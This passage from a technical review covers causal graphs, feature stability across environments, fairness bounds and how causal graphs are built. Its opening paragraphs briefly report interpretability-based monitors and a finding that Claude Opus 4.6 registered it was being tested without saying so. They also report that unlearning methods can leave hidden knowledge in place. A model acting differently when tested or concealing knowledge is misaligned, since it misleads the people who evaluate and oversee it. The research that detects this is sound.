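All of these restrictions need access to the right internal variable, and the teams that build tools for finding such variables have lowered their ambitions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking a model down completely into understandable parts and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

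One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Tools that translate activations into text have improved enough for Anthropic to base monitors on them, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. A language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second model reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Even so, the researchers used the tool to find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 registered that it was being tested without mentioning it, and they confirmed these findings with other methods. A developer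 could use such a description to decide which variable to test, but would still need an intervention to show that the output depends on that variable.

Other tools read out single concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved method for using a model's middle layers to recover the intermediate concepts in its reasoning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, detected harmful text using individual neurons chosen without training on labelled examples. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels, so labels still help even where a model's own units are fairly easy to interpret.

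In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier evidence to the contrary came largely from flaws in older networks and tools. If he is right, candidate variables will be much easier to find, though a persona could still be spread over many neurons that each make sense individually.

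Forbidding a feature is also harder than monitoring it, because a monitor can work by detecting one reliable sign of the persona, while a restriction has to block every way the model could encode it. The misalignment that returned in the second epoch shows that restricting one direction may not be enough. Shone and Dunlap found a similar problem in models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model could fail every question about a subject and still contain the answers.

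## What must be stated for identification, and what can be done with less

Deleting a column, penalizing a reward model and blocking a direction in the weights all rest on assumptions about how the data arose. The skin clinic shows how much depends on each assumption. Suppose the clinic now keeps a table with two features, a dermatologist's score for the look of each lesion and whether the lesion has ink. The causal graph is

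malignancy → look → ink ← S,

where S, as in the aspirin example, marks a mechanism that may differ between clinics. Here only marking habits differ.

If this graph is right, a model may use the look alone or the look and the ink together. Adding ink does no harm, because it carries no further information about cancer once the look is known. The model must not use ink alone, because the relationship between ink and cancer depends on the clinic.

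### Six statements behind one permission

To reach that answer, an engineer must state six things: what the variables are and how the clinic measures them, which arrows are absent, which common causes are absent, whether selection affected the data, which mechanisms may change, and whether every relevant combination of values occurs. In each row below, one of these statements is false and the others are unchanged. Features are "stable" if the best prediction from them is the same at every clinic.

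| What the graph gets wrong | Look alone | Look and ink |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stable | Stable |
| Measurement: the score is only a rough version of what the doctor saw | Stable | Unstable |
| Absent arrow: some doctors mark a lesion after seeing its biopsy result | Stable | Unstable |
| Absent common cause: a family history of cancer raises the risk and makes doctors readier to mark | Stable | Unstable |
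| Selection: the archive drops half of the benign lesions that have no ink | Unstable | Stable |
| Changing mechanisms: clinics also score the look differently | Unstable | Unstable |
| Overlap: doctors mark every ugly lesion and no others | Stable | Undetermined |

A classifier usually measures a lesion's look imperfectly from a photograph, and how much ink improves its predictions then depends on the clinic's habits. Whether the classifier may use ink depends on whether "look" means the lesion's appearance or the score in the table, so an engineer who doesn't specify which leaves that question open.

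The choice of variables comes even earlier. Cho notes that anyone who names smoking as the cause of lung cancer has decided to leave out other possible causes, such as a gene mutation or a farmer's decision to grow tobacco.

Family history and the incomplete archive both create an association between ink and cancer among lesions that look alike, but the model has to leave ink out in the first case and include it in the second. For example, two clinics each see 1,000 lesions with the same look, 200 of them malignant. One clinic inks 90% of its lesions and the other 10%, regardless of malignancy. Each archive then drops half of the unmarked benign lesions, which leaves 960 lesions in the first, 21% of them malignant, and 640 in the second, 31% of them malignant. A model that uses only the look would therefore learn different risks from the two archives. In both archives, though, 20% of marked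 lesions and 33% of unmarked ones are malignant. But the patients' actual risk is 20% with or without ink, so the engineer also has to know the archiving rule and correct for it.

In the overlap case, the graph permits both features, but the records contain no ugly lesion without ink, so they can't determine how a model will treat one.

### What data can refute

The graph has one implication that the clinic can test with its own records: among lesions that look alike, ink and cancer are unrelated. If the records show a relation, the clinic can reject the graph but can't tell which mistake to correct, because a rough score, biopsy results, family history and the incomplete archive would each produce such a relation.

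If the claim survives, three graphs still fit:

- malignancy → look → ink
- malignancy ← look ← ink
- malignancy ← look → ink

All three graphs imply that ink and malignancy are unrelated given the look, and they imply no other independence. Researchers call such graphs Markov equivalent. Any distribution that one can produce, the others can too, so no number of records can tell them apart. The data can rule out malignancy → look ← ink. In that graph the look is a common effect, so ink and malignancy are unrelated until the look is known.

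*Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a single graph to represent a set of equivalent graphs. This graph has an arrow wherever all the graphs in the set agree on the direction and a plain line wherever they don't. Outside knowledge can turn a line into an arrow, and that arrow can determine the direction of other lines. At the clinic, if we know that cancer affects the look, then the look must affect the ink, because the opposite arrow would make the look a common effect of cancer and ink, which it isn't in any of the equivalent graphs.

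The direction of a single arrow in a causal graph can decide whether a model may use a feature. Suppose obesity and diabetes are the only variables, and the mechanism that produces obesity differs between regions. If obesity causes diabetes, the risk of diabetes at a given weight is the same everywhere, and a model may use weight. If diabetes causes obesity, perhaps through insulin treatment, that risk varies between regions, and the model may not use weight. Neither graph implies that the two variables are independent, so records from one region fit both.

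Records from a second region would help distinguish between the two graphs. The first graph predicts that the risk of diabetes at a given weight is the same in both regions, while the second predicts that the overall rate of diabetes is the same. But this test assumes that only the mechanism for obesity differs between the regions, and it can't show what will change in a third region.

### Twelve features and three predictors

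Even someone with a complete and correct graph can draw the wrong rule from it. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim show this with an example in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*. Every variable is 0 or 1, and there are twelve features:

- Ten are causes of the label. The label is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, except that a hidden disturbance reverses it 20% of the time.
- W records the hidden disturbance. The record is almost perfect in the two source environments, where the training data come from, but in the target environment it is a coin flip.
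- Z is an effect of the label. It copies the label 90% of the time and copies W otherwise.

How often the ten causes occur also differs between environments. The mechanisms for the label and for Z stay the same. Three simple predictors have these error rates:

| Predictor | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
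| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first predictor uses W to undo the disturbance, which works until W stops recording it. Someone choosing by accuracy in the source environments would pick this predictor. A predictor that uses only the ten causes has the same error in every environment, but it always makes at least four times as many mistakes as the predictor that uses an effect of the label. "Use only causes" is therefore not the general rule, even when the label's mechanism is constant and the data include every cause except pure noise.

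A rule that allowed only stable features would also exclude Z. W influences Z, and W's mechanism changes, so the relation between Z and the label is not strictly the same everywhere. The change does little damage because Z can only be wrong when it copies W, which happens 10% of the time. A graph alone can't show this, since an arrow looks the same whether the influence is weak or strong, so the engineer also needs to know how much error the changing mechanisms could cause.

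### Bounding the worst error

Jalaldoust and colleagues propose a method for calculating that error. It takes a predictor, data from the source environments and a selection diagram, and searches the target environments consistent with the data and the diagram for the one where the predictor's error is highest.

This is possible even though the hidden noise could take any form. If a feature and a label are both 0 or 1, the label can respond to the feature in only four ways. It can always be 0, always be 1, copy the feature or reverse it. The noise only determines which of the four applies to a given case, so an unknown equation reduces to four unknown probabilities. The source data restrict these probabilities, and so does each statement that two environments share a mechanism. For small discrete problems, solving an optimization problem then gives the highest error these restrictions allow,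 and the researchers prove that no tighter bound follows from the same information.

In one of their examples, a predictor with a single feature has an error rate of 11% in the first source and 6% in the second. The target shares the label's mechanism with the first source and the feature's mechanism with the second. Given this information, the predictor's error rate in the target could be as high as about 18%, so neither source's error rate reliably indicates the target's, even though both of the target's mechanisms appear in the sources.

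For larger problems, neural networks replace the equations. Mechanisms that the target shares with a source can be fitted directly, and the search varies only the others. In the twelve-feature example, the search found a worst error of about 90% for the predictor that uses W, 20% for the one that uses the causes and 5% for the one that uses Z.

Two of these figures are too low. By the example's equations, if the number of causes equal to 1 is nearly always even and W nearly always records the opposite of the disturbance, Z's error approaches 10% and the error of the predictor that uses W approaches 100%. The theorem concerns the true maximum, but the experiment searched for it by gradual improvement, which can stop before reaching it, so such a figure is only the worst case found so far. Here the ranking does not change, since 10% is still better than 20%.

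The researchers also use the search to train a predictor:

1. Start with any predictor.
2. Find the compatible environment where it does worst, and generate data from that environment.
3. Retrain the predictor to make its largest error over all the generated datasets as small as possible.
4. Repeat until the search finds no environment that is noticeably worse.

On the twelve features, this procedure arrived at Z by itself. On the coloured digits, the first environment it generated linked green almost perfectly to one label, so the retrained predictor used colour. The next environment reversed the link, and the predictor's error there was close to 100%. After training on both, the predictor used shape, and its worst error was about 25%, the same as a greyscale model's. The researchers accept that comparing this with invariant risk minimization would be unfair, because they gave their method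 a diagram showing that the link between colour and label could change.

### Fairness when the graph or the effect is uncertain

The same reduction to a few kinds of response works for fairness. In the admissions example, the direct effect of sex was either −8 points or zero, depending on an unrecorded aptitude. In *PC-Fairness*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) calculate the full range of values such an effect could take, given the graph and the data. The model is fair by that standard if the whole range lies within the tolerance, and unfair if the whole range lies outside it. Otherwise, the data aren't enough to determine whether the model is fair.

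The usefulness of the range depends mostly on hidden common causes. In a simulation without any, the true effect of a protected attribute along the chosen paths was 0.179. An earlier method gave a range of −0.261 to 0.266, and the new one gave 0.177 to 0.184. With a tolerance of 0.1, the earlier result was inconclusive, while the new one established discrimination.

In a second simulation, which allowed a hidden common cause, the true effect for one group was 0.151 and the range ran from −0.455 to 0.545. The range was exactly 1 wide for all four groups tested. That is the widest possible range for an effect on a probability once the group's actual rate of favourable decisions is known, so the data gave no information about what would have happened otherwise. Bounds let an engineer leave a common cause unspecified, but the resulting range may be uninformative.

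The calculation also grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes can respond to them in 256 ways, and one with five such causes can respond in more than four billion. Wu and colleagues point out that only the variables responsible for the ambiguity need this treatment.

Zuo and colleagues deal with a graph in which some lines have no direction. Their requirement lets the builder name admissible attributes, through which an influence counts as fair. A construction firm might admit strength, even though gender influences it. For every value x of the admissible attributes, the prediction Ŷ must satisfy

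P(Ŷ = y | do(gender = a), do(strength = x)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(gender = a′), do(strength = x)).

This requirement compares averages over the population, so it is weaker than counterfactual fairness but easier to identify. Zuo and colleagues prove that the two sides are identified exactly when no undirected line joins gender or strength to any other variable. Suppose the firm also records past manual work, and the graph doesn't show whether the work built the strength or strong people chose the work. Setting strength by hand would change the work history only if strong people chose the work, so the builder can't calculate the requirement without knowing which happened.

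When this happens, they list the possible directions, calculate the unfairness under each and penalize the average. This gives training a quantity to minimize but weakens the guarantee. If the unfairness is 0.2 under one direction and zero under the other, the average is 0.1, which is wrong either way. A cautious builder would penalize the larger value. The I-SPEC method for medical predictors took this cautious approach by requiring stability under every compatible graph.

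Where the requirement is identified, a penalty can preserve more accuracy than a ban on features. On simulated data, a model restricted to features that a sensitive attribute such as gender definitely doesn't influence was almost perfectly fair but much less accurate than an unrestricted model. A model that used all the features with a suitable penalty was nearly as fair as the restricted model and nearly as accurate as the unrestricted one. On records of 32,581 borrowers, with age as the sensitive attribute, the ban was impossible because age might influence every other feature.

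These results assume no hidden common causes and no selection. This is a strong assumption for loan records, because a lender learns whether somebody repays only if it grants the loan.

### Choosing with a few labelled cases

Sometimes an engineer can replace missing assumptions with a little data from the target setting, where the model will be used. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines how many labelled cases this takes. The engineer has plenty of source data, a few labelled target cases and a list of feature sets that might be stable. The list is longer when the graph is less complete.

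Their example is a simplified model of skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms:

- label := cause₁ + cause₂ + noise
- symptom₁ := label + noise
- symptom₂ := label + noise

Each noise term has variance 1. In the target population, both causes and the first symptom shift upwards by an amount t, while the mechanism for the second symptom stays the same. The mean squared errors in the target, for linear models trained on unlimited source data, are:

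| Features | Formula | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causes and second symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The full feature set is best until t reaches about 1.2, and after that leaving out the first symptom is best. Using only the causes is never best. However, t can't be determined from source data, and Kostin and colleagues note that no amount of source data alone can establish that a feature set will be stable in the target. For example, if two source environments differ only in the first cause, invariant causal prediction returns only that cause, and a model built on it gets steadily worse as t grows.

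For a list of candidate sets, they prove that it is enough to have

number of target cases ≥ constant × log(number of candidates) / gap,

where the gap is the difference in target error between the best candidate and the next best. They don't give a usable value for the constant, so the formula is better for comparisons than for planning a study. With the constant set to 1 for illustration, choosing between the last two models in the table takes about 12 cases at t = 1, where the gap is 0.056, and a single case at t = 3, where it is 0.83. A gap of 0.01 would take about 70 cases with two candidates and about 620 with 512. Lengthening the list is therefore cheap compared with narrowing the gap.

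The source data must be plentiful, the best candidate must already be close to the best linear model for the target, and the number of target cases must reach a minimum that grows with the number of features.

The obvious method, which is to test every candidate on the target cases and keep the winner, can need far more data, because its requirement grows with 1/gap². For a gap of 0.01 and two candidates, about 70 cases would become about 7,000. Kostin and colleagues' procedure is more careful:

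1. Train one model per candidate set on the source data.
2. Split the target cases in half, and train a separate model on the first half alone.
3. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. If none is left, use the model trained on target cases.
4. Combine the remaining candidates using the second half, discard those whose predictions are too far from the combination, and repeat until nothing changes.

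Step 3 protects the engineer when every candidate on the list is bad. The researchers also prove that the dependence on the gap is unavoidable. With two candidates and fewer target cases than some constant divided by the gap, no method can reliably achieve the better candidate's error, even with unlimited source data.

The simulations suggest that knowing the graph helps at medium shifts, but not at small or large ones. At small shifts, the procedure did equally well with a short list of feature sets based on the graph and with all possible sets, because the full set of features was best. At large shifts, it also did equally well with either list, because a few cases were enough to expose the bad candidates. At a medium shift with only four target cases, the procedure did worse than the stable model, and a longer list made it worse still. Eight cases removed most of the difference. The theory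 covers only linear models, so it does not establish how many cases an image classifier would need.

### Where the graph comes from

Somebody still has to draw the graph, and even a good graph gives no protection if it doesn't constrain the analysis. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 causal graphs from four leading medical journals. For 70% of the graphs, the articles did not say what evidence supported the arrows. In 54% of cases, the analysis adjusted for different variables from those the graph called for. Some of these researchers lacked data on a confounder they had drawn, and others adjusted for variables that were not in the graph.

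In *Building causal models in pain research*, De Paepe, Gibby and colleagues (2025) carefully built a causal graph to study whether poor executive functioning, roughly the ability to hold and switch attention, keeps people in severe chronic pain. Eight researchers spent two half-days on the graph, seven people with chronic pain contributed in a separate workshop, and the team extracted the variables used in five earlier studies. The resulting graph had 18 confounders, whereas the earlier studies had adjusted for between one and eight.

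The researchers spent much of their time defining variables. They defined "executive functioning" as the difference between two scores on a particular test, and as they wrote out the definitions they found that some variables overlapped, such as pain anxiety and pain-related fear. They started with every arrow that the order of events allowed and then argued about which to remove. When in doubt, they kept the arrow, because leaving one out is the stronger claim. They couldn't agree whether habits such as smoking and exercise were a common cause of executive functioning and pain or a step on the path from the first to the second, so they planned to run the analysis both ways. An engineer unsure about an arrow could also run the analysis with and without it and see whether the permitted features change.

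People also interpret an expert's explanation differently. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) cites a study in which two coders read the same verbal explanations. When one coder found a causal link between two factors, the other found it 77% of the time. Identification depends on chains and common effects, not on single links. If agreement on different links were independent, then when one coder found both links of a chain, the other would find both only 59% of the time.

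Language models can propose graphs much faster, but they are weak at judging whether an arrow exists, and identification is most sensitive to errors of that kind. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) tested one language model on standard networks with known arrows. The model was better at giving an arrow's direction than at deciding whether the arrow exists. On two networks, it was right about existence only 52% and 44% of the time. Some mistakes are understandable. For example, a kinked breathing tube could plausibly affect blood flow through the lungs, but the network has no causal relation between them.

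The choice of language model matters too. In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, four models extracted relations from the same 9,978 abstracts with the same instructions. Any two graphs shared only 6% to 11% of their combined links, although human experts judged 85% to 100% of each model's links correct. Most of the links that one model missed and another found were therefore also correct. These were general knowledge graphs, not causal ones, but similar omissions could be a serious problem in a causal graph, where leaving out an arrow means claiming that there is no direct effect.

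Tests can also overstate how well such systems perform. The synthetic tests in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) used variable descriptions that a language model had written from the true graph, which the researchers consider more informative than real documentation would be. Language models may also have memorized benchmark graphs, though *DMCD* (2026) checked its own system for signs of memorization and found none.

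The more promising designs use a language model or an expert for part of the job. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) has a language model build a hospital's graph in five steps. The model starts with only the intervention and the outcome, then works backwards from the intervention, adding common causes until the graph contains enough of them to identify the effect. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) starts from many graphs that fit the data and asks an expert about the pair of variables for which an answer would narrow down the graphs most. It allows for error in each answer, so one mistake doesn't permanently rule out the right graph.

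*CausalGuard* (2026) combines estimates from several causal graphs instead of relying on one. A language model proposes the graphs, independence tests remove those that conflict with the data, and the method gives more weight to graphs that fit better. However, neither the tests nor the weights can distinguish between equivalent graphs. If none of the proposed graphs includes an unrecorded common cause, combining them won't correct for it.
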